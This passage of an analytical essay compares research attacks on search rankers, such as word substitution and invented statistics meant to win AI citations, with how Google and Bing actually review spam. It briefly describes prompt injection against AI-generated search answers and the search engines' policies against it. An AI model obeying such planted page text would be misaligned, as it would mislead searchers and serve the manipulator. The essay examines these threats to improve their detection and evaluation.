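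A Google rater who spots a bad synonym can't demote the page. The reviewers who can impose a manual action do a different job, and Google does not present the rater manual as their instructions. Researchers who compare their annotators with "human review" at a search engine need to specify whether they mean the raters or these reviewers.

### Bing's guidelines

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has changed the wording of its guidelines for site owners over time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Updates Webmaster Guidelines* (2014) quotes Bing's first rule on keyword stuffing, which forbade stuffing a page with keywords "with the sole intent" of ranking higher. The penalty, then and later, could be demotion or removal from the results.

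Search Engine Journal described a thorough rewrite of Bing's guidelines in February 2026. The section on keyword stuffing is now titled "Keyword Stuffing and Artificially Engineered Language" and also covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. That title describes word substitution more closely than any of Google's named practices do, because PRADA chooses replacement words for their effect on a machine. It is less clear how Bing would recognise such language when the result looks like a typing error. The guidelines describe what Bing forbids, but they do not show that its software can find every case.

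### Manipulating AI-generated answers

Google and Microsoft now also show answers that a language model has written from web pages. Google's AI Overviews summarise a topic within the search results, while its AI Mode is a separate way of searching. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, draws on Bing.

Bing was the first to make a rule against prompt injection, which means placing text on a page that a language model will take as instructions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes the July 2024 rule, which threatened demotion or delisting. When Bing rewrote its guidelines in 2026, it expanded the rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* noted that Bing had also extended the guidelines to Copilot and to the search results it supplies to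 other companies' AI systems.

Google did not add attempts to manipulate generative AI responses to its definition of spam until 15 May 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the update applied existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones, and quotes Google as saying it wanted to clarify that the policies apply to "all of Google Search".

This wording should cover the plainest cases in the research on generative engine optimisation, such as invented statistics or fake reviews added to make a model recommend a product. Accurate statistics are harder to classify because they can help readers as well as attract citations. Google would also have to judge the purpose of changes like those in Li and colleagues' rewrites, since an editor might make them to help readers. Search Engine Roundtable said only that common tips for getting a brand into AI answers "might be" against the policy.

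### Two pages that the tests would misjudge

Suppose a primary school closes and lets its web address lapse. A marketing company buys the address and publishes a well-edited guide to online casinos, with links that earn it a commission. The guide has no spelling mistakes and a low perplexity, an acceptability classifier would label every sentence acceptable, and an annotator who read only the text would have no reason to suspect an attack. But it breaks Google's rule on expired domains, and casino content on a former elementary school site is one of Google's examples. Google advises raters to confirm such cases by looking up the address in the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages.

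Suppose a retired mechanic keeps a page of notes on repairing an old tractor. He writes in fragments without capital letters, spells "carburettor" three ways, and lists forty part numbers, most of them next to the word "gasket". A language model would assign very low probability to the numbers, a grammar checker would flag almost every line, and a count-based detector like OSD might treat "gasket" as keyword stuffing. But he wrote the page to help other owners, and no Google policy forbids bad spelling. Google lists sharing personal experience among the beneficial purposes of a page, and asks raters to consider whether an author has first-hand knowledge.

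A perturbed document falls between these two. It may have a few odd words, like the mechanic's page, and a motive like the casino company's.

### Five differences from the research tests

| Point | Research tests | Review by a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One text, sometimes beside its original | A page, its site and the site's history |
| Evidence | Words alone | Words, links, layout, redirects, ownership, copies elsewhere and legal complaints |
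| Criterion | Fluency, similarity or word counts | Purpose and value to visitors |
| Share that is spam | Chosen by the experimenter | Not public |
| Adaptation | A fixed formula or model | Regular updates |

The 2026 work on AI answers is a partial exception on the third point, since Nimase and colleagues had a model judge whether a text was manipulative. But they gave the model only the text, and the casino guide shows how little a text may reveal about its purpose.

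A search engine can use evidence that no text test has, such as legal complaints. If Google receives many valid copyright removal requests about a site, it can rank the site's other pages lower too, regardless of their text.

Google has claimed since 2019 that its search results are 99% free of spam, which is the closest thing to a public figure for the share of spam. If that means one result in a hundred is spam, a person who looks at ten results per search would see a spam result about once every ten searches. But the claim covers only the results left after filtering, so it does not give the base rate, the share of spam among all the pages Google examines. Google would presumably also count a manipulated page as spam-free if nobody had noticed it.

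OSD still uses the formula from 2008, while Google says it improves SpamBrain from time to time to catch new types of spam. Google also uses reports from searchers to improve its detection, and it finished rolling out another spam update in June 2026. A search engine that retrained its filter on a published attack might catch that attack soon after people began to use it and still miss the next one. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, classifiers trained on a single attack mostly missed the others.

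If a site keeps trying to get around the policies, Google may remove more of its sections from the results. The experiments in the papers also leave out this penalty, so an attack that fails on one document has no consequences for the next.

### What the companies keep to themselves

Google does not publish SpamBrain's features, training data, thresholds or false-positive rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how heavily it weighs wording relative to links and site history, whether it compares a page with an earlier copy, or whether it has ever been trained on text with substituted words. Microsoft is no more open about Bing's filters.

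The obvious motive for the secrecy is that an attacker who could query SpamBrain freely would shape text to satisfy its scores, as PAT and RAF already do with a language model's probabilities. But the secrecy means that a claim such as "evades search engine spam detection" cannot be publicly tested unless the search company takes part.

### The missing live test

Wu, Chen, Liu, Bigdeli and their colleagues ran their ranking attacks on stored collections such as MS MARCO, against rankers set up for the experiment. None reported results from a working search engine's anti-spam review. A search company may have tested word-substituted pages internally without disclosing it.

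To show that search engines are vulnerable, Liu and colleagues' survey cites a news report about a campaign that hacked 15,000 sites to influence Google's results. The attackers relied on control of other people's sites, so the case is little evidence of whether a review would catch near-synonym substitutions.

A public experiment would face serious ethical objections. Searchers would see pages that had displaced better ones, perhaps on medical or financial questions, and the researchers could not ask for their consent beforehand. Honest site owners would lose visitors. The researchers would also be breaking the rules they were studying, and Google separately forbids automated queries to check rankings without its express permission.

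The results would also be hard to interpret, because the search engine might penalize a page for reasons unrelated to the synonyms. The original and the perturbed document would both have to be online, and two nearly identical pages look like copying. If the originals came from other people's sites, both versions would count as scraped. Publishing hundreds of such pairs to get a reliable estimate would look like scaled content abuse.

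Site owners can see only part of the outcome of a spam review. Google notifies them of manual actions, but it advises owners who see a change after a spam update to review the policies themselves. A page that drops from 5th place to 40th may have failed a spam check, or the ranking system may have changed that week. A new site with no reputation might never rank well enough for adversarial edits to matter, while the same edits on an established host, such as a university's, would risk the standing of its other pages.

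A search company could avoid most of these problems by running its filters on a copy of the web that searchers never see. Independent researchers could supply the perturbed documents and their originals, and the company could publish the share of each group it flagged without revealing how the filters work.
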